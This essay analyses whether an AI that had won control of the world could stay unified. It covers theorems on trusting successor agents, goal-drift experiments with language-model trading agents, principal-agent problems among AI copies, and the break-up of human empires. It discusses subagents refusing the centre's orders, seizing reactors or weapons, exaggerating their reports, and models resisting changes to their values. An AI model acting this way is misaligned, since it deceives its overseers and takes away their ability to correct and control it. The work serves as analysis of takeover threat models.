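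An agent that assumes, without any reason, that its successors will do a task can put the task off for ever, because each successor can make the same assumption. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this the *procrastination paradox*. A victorious AI that needed a defence against asteroids might leave the work to its successor a thousand times, with no single handover appearing to go wrong.

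### Whether the theorems rule out a stable order

A successor can be loyal without a proof of stability, though Tivy treats the lack of one as an argument against any singleton. A victor can also start an exact copy of itself, which will have the same weights regardless of what anyone can prove about them. The obstacle applies to agents that demand a full proof, but a victor could settle for very strong evidence.

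Researchers have also found ways around parts of the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to build an endless line of agents in which each can justify activating the next by proof and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. It also suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which makes it much easier to trust. A victorious AI could likewise build a brilliant strategist but leave the weapons under the old system's control. That would protect it from a sudden seizure of the weapons, but not from bad advice that is cleverly argued.

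*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent when agents reason about their own reasoning. It presents two logics that avoid the problem.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities escape Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on his point. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not choose to modify the second, given the chance, a definition that suits a victorious AI and its parts. The paper then studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance.

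Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses, at the start, a single plan for every situation it might meet. They assume that the agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is then an equally good plan that produces the same behavior without rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying, because the agent settles everything in one enormous calculation and no part of it has to trust another.

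A more realistic agent makes each choice when it comes up, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it chooses red this time too and ends up with $5. Two copies in different provinces could make the same mistake even if they share a goal and neither is faulty. The theorem for this kind of agent has to assume that such situations don't arise.

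Demski and colleagues call their results "mathematical sketches" and say that such theorems are still far from offering much practical advice. *Embedded Agency* likewise notes that results on Vingean reflection had so far covered only limited decision procedures, such as aiming for "good enough".

This work does not prove that stable agency is impossible. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that these limits constrain self-improvement but do not rule it out. According to the paper, a self-improving system lacks an accurate model of how it processes information, makes mistakes and responds to changes in itself.

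The theorems make Yudkowsky's own remedy look harder to use. Tomasik suspects that a system must give up some ability to learn without limit to be easy to prove things about. If he is right, a victorious AI made of large neural networks could be very capable and still have no practical way to prove its successors safe.

### Drift in language model agents

Most experiments on present systems study goals given in instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models from 2024 manage a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. The opening instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News articles and emails then pushed the agent towards the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that served the original goal in a run without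 this pressure, minus the share in the run with it. A fall from 80 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.2, and the maximum is 1.

When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding a few sentences that called this the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift for every model.

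A harder version of the test, closer to what a subagent does, required the agent to pursue the other goal for a while as a means to the original one, then notice when it had done enough and switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested in the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which had a temporary phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments).

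Agents drifted more by failing to act than by acting. They were worse at selling the stocks left over from the temporary goal than at buying the right new ones. Under a victorious AI, a war department might similarly stop making missiles when told to but keep the ones it already had.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with nonsense, drift grew with the amount of nonsense. They think the agents were partly imitating their own earlier behavior, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

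If agents imitate their own record, they might also imitate another agent's. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using newer models in the same trading game. On their own, all the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters under pressure. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when allowed to reason at length, seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

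After a 32-quarter temporary phase, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money in the right stocks but kept the ones they had inherited from GPT-4o mini. Capable subagents can therefore inherit a weaker predecessor's mistakes along with its work, even when the original instructions are still available.

Testing whether a model sticks to its original instructions would not reliably identify the models vulnerable to inherited drift. Menon and colleagues gave each model a user message that directly contradicted those instructions. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at sticking to its instructions, yet was one of the most prone to inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user instead, but reliably switched goals when the researchers rewrote its original instructions halfway through a run. After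 the same rewrite, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

These results depend heavily on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, or because the runs were shorter. They used ten random variations of each trading experiment and five of each emergency-room experiment. The 30-quarter takeover test started from a single GPT-4o mini run.

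The takeover tests show that a goal can be lost or repaired at a handover, and that the rates vary widely between models. Because the work changed hands only once in these tests, they don't show how errors grow in a team of agents nine levels deep or provide a realistic figure to replace the 95 percent in the arithmetic above.

### Drifting from a task and drifting from a final goal

An agent that forgets it was supposed to maximise profit has not necessarily changed what it cares about most. It may have wanted to help all along and only changed its mind about how. Arike and colleagues found some evidence for this. Emails that appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by describing a pension fund that needed higher returns, caused more drift than blunt demands did, which suggests that the drift came from a disposition to help that the agent had kept from its training.

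Task drift is also easier to correct. The goal is in the instructions, so the centre can restart the agent with a clean record, and nothing in these experiments gave the agent a reason to resist. A system whose final goal had changed would have such a reason. Arike and colleagues warn that they tested only goals given in a prompt. They point to work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which a model sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values without being told to. Goals that come from training may therefore be more stable than prompted ones, but also harder to correct if they go wrong.

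Task drift could still help break up a regime run by many AI agents. A subagent that controls a reactor and has lost track of its task can refuse the centre's orders even if its deepest values haven't changed. If it serves its province long enough and learns by changing its weights, it could also come to treat the means it was given as a final goal. The trading experiments tested only for early signs of this, since the models' weights never changed.

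A victor might respond by making its subagents hold firmly to their goals, but Menon and colleagues note that agents which resist drift may also resist correction. The victor needs subagents that ignore pressure from everyone except the centre and can tell when an instruction really comes from the centre.

### Whether a victor would refuse to build successors

Salib argues that most AI systems would hold back from improving themselves because the improved version might be disloyal. He thinks whether a system holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning the improved version. A system that recognises the danger before it can align a successor should hold back. He expects this order to be common because recognising the danger takes less skill than self-improvement, which requires cutting-edge research ability.

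People have not shown much of this restraint. They can't reliably align advanced AI, and many of them know the danger, but Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reports that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having AI do more to design and build its successor. Competition is one reason, since a company that stops may only fall behind. Tomasik expects competing AI systems to face the same pressure, so they may improve themselves quickly even if that makes their goals less secure. A victor has no rivals left, so Salib's argument fits it better than it fits the companies or AI systems still fighting for power. But the victor may already be the product of many hurried handovers by the time it wins.

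An AI that refused to build successors could still become more capable. It could run on faster processors, start more copies, and build narrow tools with almost no goals of their own. It could also assign short-lived copies to work on the alignment problem, delete each one after its task, and forbid copies from making further copies, so that its goal never passed through more than one handover. These methods are safer than training a new mind, but they may bring smaller gains.

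A complete halt to technological progress would be riskier over very long periods. Finnveden and colleagues note in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution which stopped progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. That deadline is so distant that a victor could spend millions of years on alignment before it had to risk further progress.

A more immediate difficulty is that every part of the AI, not just the centre, has to refrain from building smarter subordinates. A part that is losing a dispute over computing power could gain a great deal from building one, and a part that expects the centre to delete it would have little to lose. The centre can prevent this only while its parts still obey it.

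## Whether agents with a shared goal still have conflicting incentives

Even if every copy and subagent kept the victor's goal perfectly, they would still have different jobs, and each would need electricity, chips and land that another could use. Government ministers fight over budgets even when they belong to the same party and want much the same things for the country. Whether copies and subagents would also fight over resources depends on why ministers do.

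### The principal-agent problem

Economists call someone who delegates a task the *principal* and whoever does it the *agent*. Suppose the owner of a power station hires a manager. The owner can't watch all day, so the manager may skip inspections (*hidden action*). The manager also knows better than the owner how much coal the station needs, and may ask for too much to make the job easier (*hidden information*). The owner could pay a bonus for every unit of electricity, but the manager might then run the turbines until they break, because the bonus rewards output but not upkeep.

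In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson describes two ways the owner can lose. The manager may collect "agency rents", the extra pay a manager can get when the owner and rival managers can't see everything that manager knows and does. The owner may also get less of what they wanted, which Hanson calls agency failure.

Teams have a similar problem. Suppose ten workers share their output equally, and one of them could produce another $100 with extra effort that they would want at least $30 to make. The worker would get only $10 of the $100, so they wouldn't make the effort. A worker who cared about the whole team's gain would.

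If the power station's manager wanted exactly what the owner wants, the owner's inability to see everything would do much less harm. The manager would inspect the turbines unwatched, ask for the right amount of coal, and ignore the bonus whenever it conflicted with upkeep, so only honest mistakes would remain. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply this reasoning to a supervisor AI and its subagents in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They say that unequal information is not a problem in itself, because agents with fully aligned incentives report truthfully.

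### The case that AI removes these costs

Large firms have many advantages over small ones, but the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, which limits how large firms get. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that AI would mostly remove this limit. If every worker in a company were an AI that wanted what the chief executive wanted, almost all the costs of differing values would disappear, including the cost of monitoring workers. Looking only at efficiency, he sees no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy.

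In the comments on his post, Dai gives the example of a monopolist who would like to charge each buyer a penny less than the product is worth to them. The monopolist can't just ask buyers what it is worth, because they would name a low figure, so the monopolist sets one price and loses some sales that would have benefited both sides. Copies with the same values could ask each other and believe the answers.

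Hadfield and Koh (2025) add in *An Economy of AI Agents* that most people dislike work, whereas designers could in principle give AI agents reward functions that leave no temptation to shirk. They also warn that nobody can be sure what today's AI agents are optimizing.

The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It claims that such a firm would have no internal principal-agent problem, though its author is only 25 percent sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. It adds in a footnote that the problem would get worse between the AI managers, who would know everything, and the outside shareholders, who would know almost nothing. Humans before a takeover would be in much the same position as those shareholders.

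All of this is theory, and Dai points out that many intellectuals once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets. The argument also assumes that the workers share the goal of the whole. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI services each optimized for one task would probably have principal-agent problems with one another, so the argument would not hold for them, and Dai agreed.

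### What a shared goal leaves unsolved

Dai also quotes Hanson's caution that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Hanson said that many other factors matter, but Dai could not find a list of them and got no answer when he asked. One such factor may be lack of information. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* gives the example of doily makers who know that customers exist somewhere but have trouble finding them. Shah said that his own trouble in large companies was that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand easily, not that people had different aims.

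Team theory, developed by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, studies this situation. *Dynamic Team Theory of Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) deals with several decision makers who have different information but want to maximize the same payoff. Members of such a team gain nothing by deceiving each other if they use information well. A true report may help a teammate and cannot hurt one who knows when to ignore it, and whatever helps the teammate helps the sender equally.

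Agents with a shared goal can still settle on a plan that isn't the best one. A team's plan is *person-by-person optimal* if no member could improve the result by changing only their own part. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) notes that the best plan always meets this condition, but that a plan can meet it without being the best. In the two-button game that Demski and colleagues describe, choosing red both times meets the condition, even though choosing green both times gives a better result.

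A centre could solve this by announcing "green". The announcement may be unnecessary, because *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) proves that, in a class of problems where members act in sequence, each member can work out the solution a manager would choose. Identical copies seem well suited to doing this, since they would reason alike. But for some problems, no computer could finish the calculation in a useful time, however loyal the members are.

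Current AI agents coordinate badly even when they share a task. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built problems from legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each problem, they identified a set of key facts that were all needed, and together sufficient, for the right decision. Across eight language models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were spread among several agents than when one agent had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in the documents themselves.

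Honest agents could also hurt their team's performance just by sending messages. In one set of tax problems, some agents held none of the key facts. When Park and colleagues gave those agents background documents to read, the team's success rate fell from 69.7 to 22.5 percent. Deleting those agents' messages before the final decision restored it to about 69 percent.

These gaps partly reflect the design. Park and colleagues used only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when given all the facts, which favours the single agent. They also limited the length of messages. On two sets of legal problems, raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 percent. Training also helped. After they trained a small model only on the quality of the final decision, its coordinator consulted every teammate in all problems, up from 81 percent. The model's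 score on contract problems rose from 12 to 22 percent, but barely changed on merger agreements it had not trained on.

A victorious AI could therefore lose a great deal to poor coordination even if all its parts were loyal. These losses would make it less efficient, but would not by themselves give any part a reason to resist the centre.

### Tivy's case that departments become rivals

In his Palladium essay, Tivy argues that departments would have such a reason. In his view, a large power needs specialized bodies for intelligence, defence and industry, and each develops its own politics. The need for specialists is hard to dispute, but a centre made of copies could reassign them more easily than a government can retrain its officials.

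Uncertainty about means can also create rival systems. A superintelligence might not know whether to build on heavy industry or on self-replicating nanotechnology. Tivy thinks it may have to build both and compare them, and that the two systems would then compete for space and resources. This is his strongest point, because copies can't settle the question by pooling evidence that doesn't exist yet. But copies with a shared goal would want the better system to win the trial, even if that meant shutting down their own. They would fight over the result only if years of separate work had changed what they wanted or their idea of what counts as a factory.

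Tivy then claims that even if the departments agree on ultimate values, "their practical incentives are irreconcilable". His evidence is the behaviour of human agencies, armies and cities. But a general who shares the finance minister's hopes for the country also wants promotion and the respect of other officers, and a bigger army helps with both. Without those private goals, the general would want the budget spent wherever it did the most good. Because people never share all their goals, the human cases don't show what happens when agents do.

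He also argues that no ruler could govern the departments by a rational scheme and keep them working. Even a superintelligent dictator would either govern less effectively as the departments adapted to evade him, or absorb so much of their chaos that he became incoherent himself. But the departments would evade the dictator only if they already wanted something different from what he wanted. The dictator's ability to take in so much information is a separate problem, which better computers might solve.

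Finally, Tivy says that without an outside threat, every ambition inside the order turns towards independence from the rest. An outside enemy gives people with different interests one interest in common. Agents that share all their goals wouldn't need an enemy to unite them. But if the goals of a victorious AI's agents had begun to diverge, there would be no enemy left to hold them together.

### Two copies divide 100 units of power

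Suppose one copy runs energy, another runs defence, and the centre has 100 units of power to divide between them. If energy gets E units and defence gets D, the total result is

a√E + b√D

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of power helps less than the one before. Only the energy copy knows a, which measures how much good power would do in its department, and only the defence copy knows b, the same measure for defence. The centre asks for both numbers, accepts any answer from 1 to 4, and gives the energy department 100a²/(a² + b²) units. This is the best division if both answers are true. The true values this month are a = 1 and b = 2.

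| What the copies want | Energy reports | Defence reports | Energy gets | Defence gets | Total result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want the best total | 1 | 2 | 20 | 80 | 22.4 |
| Energy wants its own output, defence reports honestly | 4 | 2 | 80 | 20 | 17.9 |
| Each wants its own output | 4 | 4 | 50 | 50 | 21.2 |

An energy copy that wants the best total has no reason to exaggerate, because a false report of 4 would reduce the total from 22.4 to 17.9. But if its training rewarded it only for its own department's output, it would have a reason to exaggerate, because the same false report would raise that output from 4.5 to 8.9. If both copies were trained this way, both would report 4 every month whatever their needs, and the centre couldn't learn those needs by asking.

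The total is lowest when only one copy exaggerates. If a loyal defence copy knew this and couldn't convince the centre that the energy copy was lying, it would do better to lie too, because that would raise the total from 17.9 to 21.2. One department with its own goal can therefore give loyal departments a reason to deceive the centre.

Losing 5 percent of the total to exaggeration is far less serious than a war. But a copy that wants output for its own department also has a reason to want its own reactor, so that the centre can't reduce its share.

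### How a department's output could become its goal

Dai and Tivy could both be right about different systems. Dai describes copies that treat their department's work as a means to the common goal, while Tivy describes departments that behave as if their own work were the goal. Which description fits a victorious AI depends on whether its agents would keep treating their assigned subgoals as means to the common goal.

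Human pay is a poor guide to the incentives of AI agents, because training an AI system on a score can change what the system wants. A manager who gets a bonus for producing more electricity usually wants the money, not the electricity. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents now typically train on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. Dai thinks copies of a general AI could specialize and "probably" stay loyal to the whole, but he offers no evidence. The experiments on emergent misalignment give reason to doubt his view, because narrow training changed models' behaviour on unrelated questions.

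A victor could keep its copies' weights fixed and give each copy its job in written instructions. If the copies had to learn by changing their weights, the victor could reward all of them for the total result. But with a thousand departments, the total would be a very poor measure of how well any one of them had done, so the victor would have a practical reason to score them separately.

Dai's proposal for running a very large company borrows Hanson's "divisions" model, in which each division works like a separate company and the chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer have to compete with other firms. Dai replied that each could keep its own profit and loss accounts, and that the company could close a division whose losses outweighed its benefits to the rest. *What fully automated firms will look like* similarly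 suggests that a firm might give more capital and computing power to departments that perform well.

Such accounts are harmless if the centre uses them only as information. If it also uses them to decide which copies to train further, multiply or delete, it will favour copies that are good at making their own accounts look good. A victorious AI would have no outside market to expose this, so much of its evidence about a department would come from that department.

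Once departments had goals of their own, the centre would need the usual remedies for agency problems: incentives, monitoring and enforcement. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) warns that these may not work on AI agents, which act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. A victorious AI could match its subagents' speed, but it might find their decisions just as hard to interpret.

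### Local knowledge and the power to refuse

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather all the knowledge that good economic decisions need, because so much of it is local, temporary or hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether powerful AI changes this. They model a headquarters and N local managers, like those of a chain of cafes. Headquarters can keep track of only K of the managers' businesses at once. Under some simplifying assumptions, central ownership is sure to produce more value if

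λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is how many times more a manager's investment is worth when headquarters directs the businesses together, and α is the share of the investment's uncoordinated value that the manager could get without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 managers and α is one half. Then λ must exceed about 7.6 if headquarters can follow 20 businesses, but only about 1.5 if it can follow all 100.

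AI raises K and turns local know-how into data that headquarters can use. Some of this happened before modern AI. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect powerful AI to centralize decisions much further.

The case for local ownership depends partly on self-interest. A cafe manager who owns the ovens works harder to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she can still earn a living if she falls out with headquarters. A copy that shared the centre's goal would learn about local conditions without that incentive. The victor could therefore let copies make local decisions without also giving them ownership and the power to refuse orders that comes with it.

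But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why an economy run entirely by AI might leave some control with local systems. Signals take time and links fail, so a local system can sometimes react faster and more reliably than a distant one. Nobody can write instructions for every situation, so local agents may need the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to become a smaller share of the economy, but one of their examples is combat drones that must respond within milliseconds. Weapons, which a faction would need most, may be among the last things a centre can run directly.

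### Whether one order can try enough ideas

A centre that knew everything its parts knew might still run short of new ideas. In a market, thousands of people can bet on ideas that most experts think are bad, and a few turn out to be right. A victorious AI could imitate this by giving a thousand copies a thousand different designs to develop. It might do better than a market, because it could avoid repeating failed experiments.

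The hard part is judging the results. If identical copies judged all thousand designs, a shared blind spot could lead them to reject every design of the kind that would have worked. To guard against this, the victor would need judges that really differed from one another, and have to let some projects continue even though it thought they were mistaken.

Such a project would need its own resources and some freedom to continue when the centre disagreed with it. It would then have much of what a faction needs, so unity would depend on its willingness to stop when the centre asked. A victor with no rivals could reduce this risk by running fewer such projects and accepting slower progress, but it would be less likely to discover mistakes that all its copies shared.

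## Why human empires broke up, and which causes would apply to AI

Human conquerors also had to give subordinates land, soldiers and money, and most large empires broke up within a few centuries. Only some of the causes would apply to an AI order.

### Three empires that broke up and one that kept reuniting

Alexander the Great died in 323 BC, aged 32, leaving an empire that stretched from Greece to India and no agreed successor. His officers settled on two kings, Alexander's half-brother Arrhidaeus and a son born after Alexander's death. They made the general Perdiccas regent and divided most of the provinces among themselves. Neither king could lead an army, and the generals soon went to war with one another. By 309 BC, the general Seleucus had won control of Babylonia, and nobody had much chance of reuniting the empire.

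The Mongol empire split along family lines. Genghis Khan gave branches of his family their own peoples and pastures, and each branch came to live off the herds and taxes of its own lands. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) dates the break-up to 1310, when an empire of 24 million square kilometres became four states, but records that the western branches had been autonomous since about 1260. If the Great Khan could no longer overrule them, the empire was united only formally after that.

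Rome's frontier armies threatened the empire's unity. Soldiers on the Rhine killed the emperor Severus Alexander in 235 and put an officer named Maximinus in his place. Over the next fifty years, armies made more than twenty men emperor and killed many of them. Rome needed large forces on several distant borders, and any of them could try to make its own commander emperor. From 260 a general named Postumus ruled Gaul and Britain as a separate state, and around 270 the Syrian city of Palmyra took Egypt and much of the east. The emperor Aurelian had reconquered both territories by 274.

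China also broke up, but it kept reuniting. In Taagepera's tables, the main Chinese state shrinks from 5.4 million square kilometres in 715 to perhaps half a million in 947, then recovers to 3.1 million by 980. China fragmented again around 1920, and the Communists reunified it in 1949. One way the imperial state kept control was by dividing authority in each province among three officials who watched one another. Historians also credit a common written language and a class of trained officials who could serve any dynasty. Copies of one AI would have even more in common, so a divided AI order might also be easier to reunite, although China's reunifications usually took a war.

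### How long empires last

Several researchers have measured how long empires last, using different definitions:

| Study | Sample | What counts as duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taagepera | 78 large states | Years above half of the peak size | Median 130 years |
| Arbesman | 41 empires, 3000 BC to AD 600 | Lifetimes based on Taagepera's earlier data | Average about 220 years |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires over 5,000 years | Years from approximate start to approximate end | Average 298 years, median 210 |

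Taagepera took his area figures mostly from historical atlases and ignored changes of ruler, so a state that kept its borders under a new conqueror counts as the same state. His median covers only states that had ended. Leaving out long-lived states that still exist, such as Russia, makes large states look shorter-lived than they are.

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) defines an empire as a ruling state with one or more subordinate states, which excludes federations of equals. Its data count Rome as one long-lasting empire regardless of who ruled it, but count each Chinese dynasty separately. The Roman Empire therefore doesn't end with the crisis of the third century, although Palmyra's kingdom is listed as one of the shortest-lived empires.

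Despite these differences, there is some agreement on the pattern. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age, and Ciliberti found the same in his larger sample. In Ciliberti's data the risk is about one in 298 each year, or 0.34 percent. The chance that an empire lasts at least *t* years is then

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/298)

Under this pattern, 3.5 percent of empires, or about six of the 168, would last a thousand years, and at least five did. The data also passed a statistical test of the pattern, though Ciliberti set the curve's average from the same data, which makes the test easier to pass.

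The risk that a human empire would break up apparently stayed constant as it aged, which weakens the hope that an order could grow safer the longer it survives. Ciliberti's explanation is that an empire competes with neighbours that keep adapting too, so it never gets ahead for good. A victorious AI would have no such neighbours, so its risk could fall over time.

Speed of conquest may also matter. Taagepera found that empires that grew slowly tended to last somewhat longer. An empire that took R years to grow from 20 to 80 percent of its peak size lasted about 25√R years on average. This formula is no basis for a forecast about AI, because the correlation is weak and Taagepera distrusts most of his rise times of twenty years or less. It would give 250 years for an empire that took a century to grow, and 25 for an AI that took over the world in one year.

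Individual empires fall, but the world as a whole has become less divided. Taagepera measured this with an "effective number" of states:

N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …)

Here A is the world's land area outside Antarctica, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas of the individual states. If four equal states shared all the land, N would be 4. Taagepera estimates that N fell from as many as a million over 5,000 years ago to 24 in 1995, and the trend would reach a single world state around the year 4000. This trend could be cited in support of a lasting singleton and the life-spans against it, but Taagepera warns against extrapolating from either. He recalls that Naroll, an earlier scholar of empires, assumed in 1967 that at least one state as large as the Soviet Union would always exist, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

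### Who removes rulers

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. He left out those who died naturally or left through a regular process such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. That left 316 rulers, and he could establish what happened to 303 of them:

| How the ruler lost power | Rulers | Share |
|---|---|---|
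| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | 11% |
| He stepped down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| An assassin killed him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power removed him | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any forced removal of a leader by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts as one.

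That coup left the Soviet Union intact, and states often stay whole when a ruler falls. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) distinguish three outcomes when a dictator loses power: the regime continues under a new leader, the country becomes a democracy, or a new dictatorship takes over. None of these requires the country to split. In 235 the whole Roman Empire passed to a new emperor, and it divided only later, when Postumus kept a region for himself instead of marching on the capital. Svolik's figures are therefore evidence of how often subordinates turn on a ruler, not of how often states break up. If a group of subagents took over the centre of an AI order and everyone else obeyed them, the order would have new rulers but remain united.

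According to Svolik, coups are common because no independent authority can enforce bargains between a dictator and his allies. If he takes more power than they agreed to, their only real deterrent is the threat to remove him. A dictator who gets away with this several times may become too strong for them to challenge. Svolik calls such rulers "established autocrats", and they tend to lose power by means other than a coup. Saddam Hussein was overthrown by a foreign army and Muammar Gaddafi by an uprising, while Stalin died after a stroke.

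An AI centre that could cut off its subagents' electricity and rewrite their weights would be much like an established autocrat, whose allies can no longer remove him, except that it would not have to fear a stroke or a foreign army. But Svolik expects few dictators to reach that position, because their allies can usually stop them first. Subagents that already had their own weapons and power stations when the war ended would have the same chance to stop the centre.

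### Ageing and succession

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in a post on Econlib (2005) whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He thought that how long they lasted depended mainly on succession. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao. A regime could try to raise loyal successors by shielding them from outside influences, but it would then risk falling behind freer rivals. Caplan therefore saw danger in technology that helps to solve the succession problem, and in movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind.

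A victorious AI would have both advantages. Even so, Caplan thought a lasting world tyranny unlikely. In a later post on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. This figure combines the chance that such a government forms with the chance that it lasts, so it doesn't measure how stable one would be once in power.

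Ageing seems to have mattered less for the average ruler than Caplan's examples suggest. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. An emperor who had reigned for thirty years was as likely to last another ten as one who had just taken the throne. Since a person's risk of dying rises with age, old age probably did not end most of these reigns.

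But these averages don't reflect the rulers who are most like an AI victor. Ending ageing would most help rulers who had already dealt with every other threat. Stalin, for example, might have ruled for decades more, whereas a dictator whom insiders overthrow after three years would gain nothing.

An AI system doesn't age, and if it keeps copies in many places, no single accident or assassination can destroy it. Its backups could still cause a succession dispute. Suppose the data centre running the central AI burns down and ten identical backups start up elsewhere. If all ten want as many factories as possible, they can follow any rule agreed in advance, such as obeying the one with the lowest serial number. But if each wants to stay in power itself, all ten have equally good claims. A victorious AI would also face the ordinary succession problem whenever it handed power to a newly trained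 system.

### Outside enemies

The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, when Germany lost the Second World War. An AI that had defeated every rival would have no outside enemy left to conquer it, except perhaps aliens.

Outsiders can also weaken a state without invading it. *AGI and Lock-in* repeats Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. It also describes how Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Both cases suggest that an order without neighbours could keep its ideas and prohibitions for longer.

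Alexander's empire gives some support to Tivy's fear that a large power without enemies would fall apart, since no outside enemy was strong enough to make the generals stop fighting one another. Rome is evidence against it, because outside attacks made the frontier armies more important and gave their commanders more chances to seize power. When the centre couldn't protect Gaul, a local general who could was an attractive alternative. A victorious AI would have less need to keep large forces under separate commanders.

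### Armed subordinates

Svolik's largest category of removals, with 205 of 303 cases, is also the one that depends most on alignment. If loyal AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, as in *AGI and Lock-in*, this kind of removal would disappear.

A victor that had not solved alignment could not count on this. It would still have some advantages over a Roman emperor, since it could test a commander in simulated battles before trusting it with real weapons. Roman soldiers often expected a new emperor to reward them, whereas AI commanders need not want pay and have no families to enrich. But an AI commander trained to hold one frontier might come to value that frontier above the rest of the order, and would then have the same reason as Postumus to keep its forces there.

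### Local resources and slow messages

An AI order on Earth would still need power stations, mines and chip factories in many places, and some part of it would have to run each of them. The Mongol branches could ignore the Great Khan because he didn't control their herds and taxes. A province with its own reactor and chip factory could ignore a central authority for a similar reason.

Such independence was dangerous in human empires because governors nearly always had private ambitions, which a subagent that kept the centre's goal would lack. A cautious victor would still avoid putting everything a faction needs in one place. It could make chips in one province and weapons in another, much as China divided authority among officials.

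Chinese rulers also moved their officials often, so that none could build up a following. An AI could replace a governor in seconds by sending a fresh copy to the province and giving it the old copy's notes. But if the old copy had learned by changing its weights, the notes would not contain everything it knew. The victor would then have to choose between an experienced governor and one that had not had time to drift.

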